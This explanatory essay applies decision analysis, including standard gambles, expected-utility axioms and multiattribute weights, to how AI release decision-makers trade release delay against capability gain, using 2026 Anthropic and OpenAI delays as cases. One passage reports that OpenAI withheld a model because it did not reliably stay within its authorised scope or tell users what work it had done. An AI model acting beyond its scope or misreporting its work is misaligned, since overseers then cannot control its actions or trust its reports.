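# Eliciting decision-makers' trade-offs between release delay and capability benefits in AI deployment

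## The release decision and the preferences behind it

A company that has trained an AI model has to choose when to release it to the public. While the company waits, users go without the model and rivals catch up, but the model that comes out later may be better. How long a wait a given improvement justifies is partly a matter of preference. Decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices systematically, has methods for measuring such preferences. The classic one is the *standard gamble*, which finds the probability at which a person is indifferent between a sure outcome and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes. In AI deployment, the people to ask would be the *decision-makers*, meaning any person or body with authority over a model's release date, such as an executive, a board, a release committee or a regulator. They trade off release delay against capability gain. *Release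 delay* is the number of weeks between a model's earliest feasible release and its actual release. *Capability gain* is the improvement over the current model that users receive at release, expressed as a share of the largest improvement under consideration.

### The delays of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay announcing that the company had held back some of its work. News reports disagreed about which work. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Anthropic had delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the six-week delay applied to the next model's pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a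 very large body of data.

Lotz is right. Anthropic is postponing the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to the paragraph of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). This delays the start of a training run. It may also delay the release, or Anthropic may make up the time.

The essay also describes a release pause but gives no length for it. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei writes that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Scripps News also reported the release pause separately from the six weeks.

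Amodei said Anthropic delayed the start of training to protect the new model's learned parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. He wrote that no incident prompted the delay. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, giving protection against theft as the reason. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company is using the time to move well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring, while smaller-scale research continues.

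Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He did not estimate what the delay would cost. In its October filing, Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A sceptical commentary, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise does not measure what investors thought of the delay.

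In an earlier case, Anthropic did delay a release. The company had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate of the effect: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The length of the delay depends on who counts as a user, because a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access in the meantime.

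OpenAI made a comparable decision on 28 September 2026, when it said it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off, in which a model that stays within scope may give up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than its predecessors, so OpenAI was withholding a capability gain. It is less clear whether this was a delay or a cancellation. CBS News wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model, while Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, wrote of a delay. Neither gave a new date.

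### What one decision reveals

Amodei (2026) acknowledged the trade-off in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI deprives people of its benefits, while building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) added that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. For the most part, we cannot infer from the delays how much Anthropic minds waiting.

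In a made-up case with the risks left out, a release committee can release a model today with a capability gain of 40%, or wait six weeks and release it with a gain of 60%. It waits, so an observer learns that it judged the extra 20 percentage points to be worth at least six weeks of delay. Its *trade-off rate*, the capability gain it would give up to avoid one more week of delay, is then at most 20/6, or about 3.3 points a week, if every week counts the same. The true rate could be 3 points or a tenth of a point, because the committee would have waited in either case. If it then refuses to wait another six weeks for a further 5 points, its rate must also be at least 5/6, or about 0.8 points a week, so the two opposite choices together bound the rate on both sides.

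Decision analysts want something more exact than an inequality. They call each dimension on which outcomes differ an *attribute* and try to find its *weight*, which is how much it matters, on a common scale, to move that attribute from the worst to the best level in its stated range while the other attribute stays at its worst. (These are not the weights of an AI model.) A decision to wait is compatible with many pairs of weights.

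Outsiders can learn even less about preferences from the real decisions of 2026 than from the made-up one, because they do not know what the alternative was. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that nobody outside will see the day it starts. The commentary accepts that the schedule moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how far. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later training stages anyway. In that case Anthropic gave up little by delaying, and we can infer little about its preferences from the delay.

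Then there is risk. What Anthropic and OpenAI said they were waiting for was mainly safety, and how much safety a delay buys is a question of belief. A small calculation shows how belief and preference get mixed up. Let a safe release today have the value 1 and a release that leads to a serious incident the value 0. Let a safe release six weeks from now have the value 1 − k, so that k stands for how much the decision-maker minds the delay. The decision-maker believes that the chance of an incident is p after a release today and q after a release in six weeks. Averaging the values by their probabilities, waiting is at least as good as releasing when

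(1 − q)(1 − k) ≥ 1 − p, which is the same as k ≤ (p − q)/(1 − q).

If a decision-maker chooses to wait because they believe waiting lowers the chance of an incident from 20% to 10%, their choice shows only that k is at most 0.11. If they believe it lowers the chance from 2% to 1%, their choice shows that k is at most 0.01. So an observer who sees only the choice can't distinguish someone who minds delay a good deal and fears the model from someone who hardly minds delay and thinks the model is nearly safe.

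Readers of Amodei's essay immediately ran into this problem. One commenter under the same post explained Anthropic's strategy by attributing to Amodei a 15–25% probability of catastrophe. Another guessed that Amodei's estimate might be under 1% if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first. These are outsiders' guesses about slightly different events, but both commenters easily reconciled the announcement with their figures.

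A pause can also have mixed motives. Johnson interprets this one as partly an attempt to nudge other companies towards a larger halt. If that is right, Anthropic also wanted to influence its rivals, and measuring only release delay and capability gain would miss that motive.

A standard gamble avoids much of this because the interviewer fixes the alternatives and states the probabilities. The respondent no longer has to estimate how dangerous a model is, only to say which of two fully described prospects is better. If respondents don't believe the stated probabilities, however, their own beliefs still affect their answers. Turning these answers into weights requires a theory of how a consistent person chooses between uncertain prospects.

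### Lotteries and the four axioms

In that theory, an *outcome* describes everything the decision-maker cares about in how things turn out, such as "release six weeks late, with 60% of the possible capability gain". A *lottery* is a list of mutually exclusive outcomes, each with a probability, where the probabilities add up to one. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with a single entry that has probability one.

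The word "lottery" may suggest blind chance. Amodei objects to imagining AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since developers can change the size of the risk. The theory allows for this. If six weeks of security work lower the chance of an incident, releasing now and releasing later are different lotteries, and the decision-maker picks between them.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions, called axioms, we can assign numbers to the outcomes. Below, L, M and N are any lotteries, and pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

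1. *Completeness*: for any L and M, the person prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent. A board choosing between a sure release in January and an even chance of December or March can rank the two or call them equally good, but it cannot answer that they are beyond comparison.
2. *Transitivity*: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. An executive who prefers a modest model in January to a better one in March, and the March model to an excellent one in June, also prefers January's to June's.
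3. *Continuity*: if L is better than M and M better than N, then for some probability p the person is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N. If an on-time release is best and cancellation worst, some gamble between the two is exactly as good to the executive as a certain six-week delay.
4. *Independence*: L is at least as good as M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N is at least as good as pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above zero. A committee that prefers a late, stronger model to an early, weaker one keeps that preference on learning that a regulator has a 30% chance of blocking the release whichever it chooses.

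Someone who would refuse any chance of a disaster, however small, whatever the benefit, violates continuity. They would keep postponing a release as long as another week lowered the risk at all. Amodei does not take that position. He writes that risks can never fall to exactly zero, and he wants to keep building.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the theorem guarantees that a *utility* function u exists, which assigns a number to every outcome so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability: p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ). Conversely, anyone who chooses by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

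The proof also shows how to measure utility. Suppose the best outcome, say the full capability gain with no delay, has utility 1, and the worst, no gain after half a year's delay, has utility 0. By continuity, some gamble between these two is as good as the full gain after twelve weeks. If, for one executive, this gamble has a 0.7 chance of the best outcome, then 0.7 is the executive's *indifference probability* for the full gain after twelve weeks, and also its utility. Suppose that, by the same method, half the gain with no delay has a utility of 0.6.

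The executive now faces a choice between half the gain with no delay, for certain, and a coin toss between the two intermediate outcomes. By independence, each outcome in the coin toss can be replaced with the gamble that is equally good. The coin toss is then equivalent to a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65 chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The certain option is equivalent to only a 0.6 chance, so the executive's two earlier answers imply that they should take the coin toss, even though they were never asked about this choice.

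The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends of the scale was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding a constant changes none of the person's choices, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes no temperature. The scale is otherwise unique, so differences in utility can be meaningfully compared. For this executive, the difference between getting the full gain at once and getting it after twelve weeks is 0.3, which is half the difference between the worst outcome and half the gain with no delay (0.6). But it is meaningless to call an outcome at 0.6 "twice as good" as one at 0.3. It is also wrong to conclude that the executive and a board member care equally about an outcome because both rate it 0.7, since each person's scale has its own zero and unit.

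A risk-averse executive can still satisfy the axioms. Suppose the same executive assigns a utility of 0.9 to the full gain after six weeks. An even chance of no delay or twelve weeks has the same average delay, but its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, so the executive prefers the certain six weeks. The utilities already include the executive's dislike of uncertainty about the date, so they do not measure only how unpleasant each week of waiting is.

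### Advice or description

One can read the axioms as advice about how to choose or as a description of how people do choose, and evidence for one reading has little bearing on the other.

The case for the axioms as advice rests on consistency. A committee that prefers a January release to March, March to June, and June to January would pay a little to swap June for March, then March for January, then January for June, ending up where it started but poorer. Most people who notice such circular preferences in themselves want to change them. The independence axiom is more contested, and most rival theories of choice weaken or drop it. A decision-maker who understands that axiom and still rejects it has no reason to be guided by utilities that depend on it.

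The axioms work less well as a description of how people choose than as advice. People in laboratory experiments violate them in regular ways, especially the independence axiom, and job pressures can cause further violations. These violations do not show that the axioms are bad advice, just as common arithmetic mistakes do not show that arithmetic is wrong. However, a decision-maker's answer to a question about gambles may differ from the utility defined in the theorem, and an analyst then has to correct the answer or ask in another way.

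Nobody knows how well the axioms describe the people who set release dates at AI laboratories. A literature search found no published standard-gamble study of them. The evidence on how standard-gamble questions perform comes from decision analysis, management research on executives in other industries, and health economics, where researchers have long put such questions to patients and the public. A few studies of attitudes to AI are closer to the subject, but they used different respondents or different methods.

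## Describing the outcomes: delay, capability and their ranges

A release committee chooses between plans, such as shipping in January or training for another three months and shipping in April. Before an interviewer can build gambles from these plans, someone has to describe each plan as an outcome people can compare. With two attributes, delay and capability, an outcome is a pair of numbers. The January plan might become "2 weeks late, with 30% of the possible gain" and the April plan "14 weeks late, with 80%". A plan that could turn out in several ways becomes a lottery over these pairs.

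Suppose that release delay ranges from 0 weeks (best) to 26 weeks (worst), which covers the roughly four months for which Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models in 2026. Capability gain ranges from 0, a model equal to the current one, to 1, the full improvement. To give respondents a concrete sense of this scale, suppose also that the current model completes 60% of a fixed set of customers' tasks and that the full improvement would raise this to 80%. A gain of 0.5 then means a model that completes 70%.

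### Holding harm fixed

Each outcome also needs a stated level of risk, which must be the same for all outcomes. Here it is a 1% chance that, within a year of release, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital network for a week. By the independence axiom, a risk that is identical in every option does not affect the comparison.

If the interviewer doesn't state the risk, respondents make their own assumptions about it, and their answers mix belief with preference, just as real release decisions do. Suppose two executives would each give up 2 percentage points of capability gain to avoid one more week of delay. The interviewer asks both to choose between releasing today with a gain of 40% and releasing in twelve weeks with a gain of 60%, and doesn't mention safety. Both would give up 24 points to avoid a twelve-week delay, and waiting adds only 20, so the first executive releases today.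 The second assumes that the company will spend the twelve weeks on safety testing, which will cut the chance of an incident from 3% to 1%. This executive would give up 5 points of gain for each percentage point of risk removed, so waiting is worth 20 + 10 = 30 points to them, and they wait. An interviewer who records only weeks and capability will conclude that the second executive would give up at most 20/12, or about 1.7, points to avoid a week of delay, when the true figure is 2.

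The executives' beliefs about safety testing still matter for the decision, so the interviewer should ask separately how likely an incident is after a release today and after a release in twelve weeks. If these estimates are kept apart from the answers about delay, the company can revise them when new test results arrive without asking anyone again how much they mind waiting. Two committee members who disagree about a release date can also find out whether they disagree about how likely an incident is or about how much delay matters.

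Some respondents will struggle to accept that a three-month delay leaves the risk unchanged. It helps to give them a reason, for example that the safety team has already finished its work and the extra time goes entirely into training. The resulting weights apply at the stated level of risk, but an executive might weigh speed against capability differently if the chance of an incident were 10%. The interviewer can check this by repeating one or two questions at that level. The alternative is to make harm a third attribute, which requires more questions and means respondents must weigh a harm such as a hospital shutdown against delay and capability.

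### What a week of delay stands for

In his 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguished fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake in a decision, from means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve something else. One can tell them apart by repeatedly asking why an objective matters. An executive asked why early release matters might answer that customers get the better model sooner, that revenue starts sooner, or that a rival may otherwise release first. Few people object to delay in itself, and it can be welcome when it gives time for safety work.

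*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of whether a laboratory should let anyone download an AI model or restrict access to it. It ranks the policies by their benefits and harms over time, minus any irreversible losses. In this analysis, restricting access matters mainly because of who goes without the model and for how long. Attackers and defenders both look for substitutes in the meantime, and if attackers find them faster, the restriction delays defenders more than the attackers it targets.

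Delay matters mostly because of its effects, so an analyst who lists both delay and those effects as attributes counts the effects twice. Suppose an executive thinks a ten-week delay is as bad as losing 20 points of capability gain, and that 12 of those points are due to lost revenue. If the analyst lists delay and revenue separately, the executive may well include revenue when asked about the delay and answer 20, then answer 12 when asked about revenue. Adding the two answers gives a total loss of 32 points, which is 60% more than the executive thinks the delay is worth.

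The analyst can avoid this in two ways. One is to drop delay and list its effects instead, such as lost revenue and users' lost benefits. This is closer to Keeney's advice, but someone then has to forecast those effects for every possible release date. The other is to keep delay as a stand-in for its effects and leave the effects off the list. The running example keeps delay because release decisions are usually framed in weeks.

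When delay is used as a stand-in, two executives with the same values but different sales forecasts will give it different weights, which again mixes beliefs with preferences. As with harm, the interviewer can fix this by stating how much revenue a week brings in and what rivals will do in the meantime. Capability gain is also partly a means to whatever customers do with the model, which is another reason to define it by customers' tasks rather than by a test score.

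### When the attributes can be judged separately

If we count delay in whole weeks and capability gain in steps of 0.1, there are already 27 × 11 = 297 possible outcomes, far too many to ask about one at a time. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out conditions under which a few questions are enough. The main one is *utility independence*. Delay is utility independent of capability gain if a person's preferences over lotteries on delay, with the gain held fixed, don't depend on the size of the gain. A person can satisfy every axiom, including the independence axiom, and still violate utility independence.

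Two questions test it:

1. The model has a capability gain of 0.2. There is an even chance of no delay or a 26-week delay. What certain delay would be exactly as good?
2. The model has a capability gain of 1. The chances are the same. What certain delay would be exactly as good?

If an executive answers "11 weeks" the first time and "6 weeks" the second, utility independence fails. Answering "11 weeks" both times passes the test but doesn't prove utility independence, because another lottery might still reveal a difference. The interviewer then has to repeat the test with the attributes swapped, asking about lotteries on capability with the delay fixed first at 2 weeks and then at 20, because utility independence may hold in only one direction.

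If it holds in both directions, we can build the utility of any outcome from four ingredients. Two of them are curves. The function uD gives the utility of delay on its own, from 1 at no delay to 0 at 26 weeks, and uC gives the utility of capability gain on its own, from 0 for no gain to 1 for the full gain. The other two are the weights, kD for delay and kC for capability, which are the utilities of two of the four extreme outcomes:

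| | No capability gain | Full capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | kD | 1 |
| 26 weeks' delay | 0 | kC |

To see how the ingredients combine, fix the gain at some level c. Because delay is utility independent of capability, the utilities of the different delays at that gain must follow the curve uD, stretched and shifted to fit between the two ends:

u(d, c) = u(26, c) + [u(0, c) − u(26, c)] · uD(d).

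Capability is also utility independent of delay, so the two ends follow the curve uC. With a 26-week delay, utility rises from 0 to kC as the gain increases, so u(26, c) = kC·uC(c). With no delay, it rises from kD to 1, so u(0, c) = kD + (1 − kD)·uC(c). Substituting both into the first formula gives

u = kD·uD + kC·uC + (1 − kD − kC)·uD·uC.

The last term describes how the attributes interact. If kD and kC sum to less than 1, the term is positive, and an early release is worth more the better the model is. If they sum to more than 1, an early release is worth less the better the model is. If they sum to exactly 1, the term is zero, which leaves the *additive* form, u = kD·uD + kC·uC. Analysts call the form *multiplicative* when the term is not zero.

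The additive form needs a stronger condition, *additive independence*, which means that the person's preferences depend only on the chances of each delay and each gain, not on how delays and gains are paired. A choice between two coin tosses tests this. One gives either the full gain with no delay or no gain after 26 weeks. The other gives either no gain with no delay or the full gain after 26 weeks. Only the first can produce the best or the worst outcome, but both offer the same chances of each delay and each gain, so someone who satisfies additive independence is indifferent between them. Their expected utilities, 1/2 and (kD + kC)/2, must then be equal, so the weights add up to 1.

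Decision-makers may well fail this test, because customers lose a lot by waiting for a model that is much better than the one they have, but nothing if it is no better. Someone who cares about delay only for that reason has a kD of zero and strictly prefers the first coin toss. They are also indifferent between all delays at a gain of 0, which is why the test above starts at a gain of 0.2. The multiplicative formula still works for them, provided that earlier test holds at every gain above zero.

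A rival's release can break utility independence. Suppose a rival will release a model in week 10 that matches a gain of 0.5. If the company's own model has a gain of 0.2, it will find customers before week 10 and almost none afterwards. The executive then regards any delay of ten weeks or more as about equally bad, and prefers a gamble with even chances of no delay or 26 weeks to a certain 11 weeks, because only the gamble offers a chance of releasing before the rival. If the company's model has the full gain, it will beat the rival's whenever it appears, and each week of delay is about equally harmful. The executive then prefers the certain 11 weeks to the gamble, which averages 13. The preference between the same two delay prospects reverses when the gain changes, so no single curve uD can describe this executive's preferences over delay.

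Commey's model includes a formula for how the benefit of a release shrinks as people find substitutes. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, and an AI model would add q to the group's capability, then releasing the AI model now instead of restricting it raises the group's expected capability t years later by q·e^(−λt). At the paper's baseline rate for defenders, 0.70 a year, this is 70% of q after six months and 25% after two years. The rate is assumed rather than measured, but the formula shows why a respondent who expects rivals to release similar models soon may see little harm in a long delay. In the running example, the interviewer therefore says that no rival will release a comparable model within the 26 weeks. If that is too unrealistic, the interviewer can ask the questions twice, once assuming a rival release and once assuming none, and keep a separate set of weights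 for each.

### Why a weight needs a range

The common statement that capability matters "twice as much" as speed cannot be turned into weights until we know how much capability and how many weeks the speaker has in mind. Parnell and Trainor (2009) note that an attribute's weight depends on both its importance and the variation in its range, and that many analysts who do not know the theory consider only importance. Keeney called neglecting the range the most common critical mistake.

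Suppose a committee has an additive utility function, linear in both delay and capability gain, with weights of 0.5 each. It values cutting the delay from 26 weeks to none as much as moving from no gain to the full gain of 100 points, so its trade-off rate is 100/26, or about 3.8 points of gain a week. The committee then learns that no plan will take longer than 13 weeks, and the analyst shortens the delay range to match. Each week matters to the committee as much as before, but the range now covers half as many weeks. Delay's weight should therefore halve relative to capability's, which gives weights of 0.33 and 0.67 when rescaled to add up to 1. If the committee mistakenly repeats "equally important" and keeps the weights at 0.5 each, its implied rate doubles to 7.7 points a week. If a four-week wait would add 20 points of gain, the committee should wait, because it needs only about 15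 points to justify the delay. With the uncorrected weights, the required gain would be 31 points, and the analysis would favour immediate release.

In experiments, people adjust their weights too little when ranges change, and sometimes not at all. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, asked psychology students to weight six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for liquefied natural gas plants. The students then did both tasks again with a different range for one attribute, for example a maximum of 15 break-ins a year instead of 20. The instructions told them to take ranges into account. Of 40 revised weights from 20 students, 19 moved in the right direction, about what chance would produce, and one was correct. The required changes were mostly small, so random error could have hidden some adjustment. The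 errors in the weights changed which option came out best in only 3 of the 40 cases.

Their second experiment made the change obvious. Students saw three cars described only by fuel economy and weight, and learned that the experimenter considered fuel economy twice as important. Every car's fuel economy was then doubled, which should have changed the ratio of the importance weights from 2 : 1 to 4 : 1. Of the 34 students in one group, 24 said the importance weights should stay the same, and 5 gave the right answer. A second group received instructions implying that a change was necessary and did no better, though Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt thought the wording may have confused these students. The two researchers suggest that people asked about importance already have a plausible range in mind, and keep using it when an experimenter changes the options.

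*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) measured how much people adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes. It compared asking people directly for the ratio between weights with inferring the weights from their judgements by regression. People adjusted too little under both methods, and the direct method was worse. The paper also introduced an index that is 0 if someone ignores a change of range and 1 if they adjust fully. According to *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009), the results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75 with a mean of 0.34, although elsewhere Monat describes the adjustments as typically half of what theory requires.

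*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments comparing three ways of asking people to weight attributes. In direct importance weighting, people rate how important each attribute is. In swing weighting, they judge how much it matters to move an attribute from its worst to its best level. In the trade-off method, they look for two options that differ on both attributes but are equally good. The index values below are Fischer's, as Monat reports them. The other columns apply them to the committee whose delay range shrank from 26 weeks to 13.

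| Method | Index | Delay's new weight | Implied trade-off rate (points a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | 1 | 0.33 | 3.8 |
| Trade-off | 0.63–0.78 | 0.38–0.41 | 4.7–5.3 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.41 | 5.3 |
| Direct importance | 0.12 | 0.48 | 7.2 |

Even with the better methods, the committee would appear to mind a week of delay 20 to 40% more than it does. Fischer's explanation is that the more a task makes people compare a change in one attribute with a change in another, the more attention they pay to ranges. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* reports a further experiment that fits this explanation. Swing and trade-off weights again responded to ranges significantly more than direct ratios did, and also more than weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which builds them up from pairwise comparisons. A standard gamble makes respondents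 compare whole outcomes, so it should do comparatively well if Fischer is right, but none of these experiments included one. The trade-off method also had a separate bias in Fischer's data, giving the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

Monat argues instead that if people won't adjust their weights to the range, analysts should stop asking them to and should use a wide range based on what respondents themselves consider excellent and terrible. He asked 42 graduate students and staff to evaluate three cars whose prices differed by less than 1%. Swing weights ranked the worst car above the second-best for 6 of the 42, because a $100 saving spanned half the price range and got too much weight. Monat's wide ranges didn't produce this error for any respondent. He had chosen nearly equal prices because he expected swing weights to perform badly with them, so the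 result does not show that wide ranges work better in general. Von Nitzsch and Weber found no advantage in weights based on an intuitive range, though Monat objects that they never asked respondents for their own extremes.

Wide ranges may also favour one attribute over the other. *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect* (Yeung and Soman, 2005) found that when the ranges of two attributes widened together, consumers shifted towards the option that was better on the easier attribute to evaluate. Most people can judge a delay of twelve weeks more easily than a capability gain of 0.6, so wide ranges could make executives look more impatient than they are.

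For release decisions, it is safest to set the delay range at 0 to 26 weeks before the interview and state both ends in every question, even if the plans under discussion differ by only a month. The interviewer can then repeat a few questions with a maximum of 13 weeks and compare the trade-off rates. If the committee's rate rises from 3.8 points a week to nearly 7.7, its members are reporting how important speed is to them in general, and the interviewer has to ask again about specific numbers of weeks.

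## Finding the weights with standard gambles

Once the ranges are set, an interviewer can find the two weights with two questions. In each, the decision-maker chooses between a sure outcome that is best on one attribute and worst on the other, and a gamble that yields either the best on both or the worst on both. Analysts call the sure outcomes *corner outcomes* because they lie at corners of a chart with delay on one axis and capability on the other.

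### The interview step by step

The interviewer first writes down the best outcome (the full gain with no delay) and the worst (no gain with a 26-week delay), along with the fixed assumptions about harm and rivals.

The description should also say how long customers will have to use the model before it is upgraded. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, measured the preferences of Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at the engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde, over ten attributes of the firm's future. Nair's indifference probability for high retained earnings with everything else at its worst was 0.75 if these conditions lasted one year, but 0.67 if they lasted three. His colleagues on the planning committee thought that a firm with cash available could make up for a bad year in the next one, but that this was less reassuring over a longer period.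 An executive may similarly be untroubled by a disappointing release if a better model can follow a month later. Suppose, then, that the company will not upgrade the model for a year after releasing it.

Next, the interviewer asks the executive to rank the best outcome, the worst outcome and the two corner outcomes. The method fails if the executive ranks either corner below the supposed worst outcome.

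It also helps to have a story that explains why anyone would face such a gamble. *Developing a Valuation Function for the Preference-Based Multiple Sclerosis Index* asked patients to imagine facing the rest of their lives in poor health and being offered a treatment that would either restore them to full health or kill them. For a release decision, the story could involve an untested training method. If it works, the company can release the fully improved model at once. If it fails, the company loses 26 weeks and ends up with a model no better than the current one.

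The interviewer can now offer the executive the first choice, between releasing a model today that is no better than the current one and trying the untested method. Choosing between two options is easier than naming the probability that makes them equal, so the interviewer states a probability of success and asks which option the executive prefers. At 100% the executive should gamble, and at 0% they should take the sure release. Anyone who answers otherwise has misunderstood the question. The interviewer then narrows the range from both ends, asking about 90%, 10%, 50%, 15% and so on. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, researchers used this "ping-pong" order with cancer patients, who saw the probabilities on a board.

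Suppose the executive gambles at 30% and above, takes the sure release at 20% and below, and can't decide at 25%. The interviewer should record the range from 20% to 30% as well as the midpoint, because the executive has not expressed a more exact preference. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used a similar method in a survey of 300 people in the UK. Participants could choose a sure life situation, choose a gamble that risked a worse one, or answer "can't choose". The risk started at 1 in 2 and fell to as little as 1 in a million. For each person, the researchers placed the point of indifference midway between the highest risk accepted and the lowest refused, on a logarithmic scale.

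An alternative is to show all the probabilities at once. Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, gave 302 members of the British public lists of eleven choices, with the risk of the bad outcome falling from 100% to 0% in steps of 10 points. This is quicker online. The survey software also prevented people from switching back and forth between the options, but that hides which respondents would have answered inconsistently. With a handful of executives, it is probably better to ask one question at a time and see who is confused.

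The interviewer then repeats the procedure with the other corner outcome. The sure option is now a slow but reliable training method that delivers the full gain after 26 weeks, and the gamble is unchanged. Suppose the executive gambles when the chance of success is 65% or more, takes the sure option when it is 55% or less, and hesitates at 60%.

### Why the answers equal the weights

Because the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, a sure outcome's utility equals its indifference probability. For an immediate release with no capability gain, the executive's indifference probability was 0.25, so u(0, 0) = 0.25. The weight kD is the increase in utility when delay moves from its worst level to its best while capability stays at its worst. Utility rises from u(26, 0) = 0 to u(0, 0) = 0.25, so kD = 0.25.

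In the same way, the executive's answer about the full gain after 26 weeks gives kC = u(26, 1) = 0.60.

So far we have used only the axioms. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) points out that an interviewer could find the utility of every outcome this way if there were only a few. For the 293 outcomes that remain in the running example, we also need utility independence.

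### From weights to a trade-off rate

We'll take the answers at face value for now, although people's answers to questions about gambles are often biased. We'll also assume that both single-attribute utilities are linear, so that every week of delay is equally bad and every point of capability equally good when the other attribute is fixed. Then uD(d) = 1 − d/26 and uC(c) = c. The interaction term has a coefficient of 1 − 0.25 − 0.60 = 0.15, which gives

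u(d, c) = 0.25(1 − d/26) + 0.60c + 0.15(1 − d/26)c.

To express the executive's dislike of delay in units of capability, we can look for an immediate release that is exactly as good as the full gain after 26 weeks. The late release has utility 0.60. With no delay, the formula simplifies to 0.25 + 0.75c, so we need

0.25 + 0.75c = 0.60, which gives c = 0.35/0.75 ≈ 0.47.

The executive would therefore be just as happy with 47% of the gain today as with all of it in 26 weeks. To the executive, a model that completes about 69% of the customers' tasks today is as good as one that completes 80% in 26 weeks. To avoid the wait, the executive would give up 53% of the gain, or about 2 percentage points of the gain per week. The same rate applies near the best outcome, where delaying the full gain by one week lowers utility by 0.40/26 ≈ 0.015, and giving up 2 points of the gain with an immediate release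 lowers it by 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015.

The rate is lower for a weaker model. If the model has only 20% of the gain, the executive would give up about 1.4 points to avoid the first week of delay. The difference comes from the positive interaction term. Cutting the delay from 26 weeks to none adds 0.25 to utility if the model is no better than the current one, and 0.40 if it has the full gain.

At Woodward-Clyde, by contrast, Nair's ten weights added up to about 4.5, well over 1, so the interaction was negative. Keeney reports that the planning committee generally felt the firm could "take care of" the other attributes if retained earnings were high. Doing well on one attribute reduced the need to do well on the rest. A company releasing an AI model might have similar preferences if it were competing for a large contract that it could win either by being early or by having a much better model.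 Once it had done one, it would have less to gain from the other. Its kD and kC would then both be high and add up to more than 1.

The executive answered with ranges, so the trade-off rate is also a range. The top and bottom rows of the table use the combinations of answers that give the lowest and highest rates.

| kD | kC | Immediate gain as good as the full gain after 26 weeks | Trade-off rate near the best outcome (points a week) | Utility of half the gain after 13 weeks |
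|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 56% | 1.7 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 47% | 2.1 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 36% | 2.5 | 0.46 |

If each answer could be off by 5 percentage points either way, the trade-off rate could therefore be off by about a fifth either way. The sign of the interaction is more certain. Even if both weights are at the top of their ranges, they add up to only 0.95, so the interaction is still positive.

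### Checking the answers

Two answers are just enough to determine two weights, so they can't reveal a mistake. To check for one, the interviewer needs to ask further questions whose answers the weights imply.

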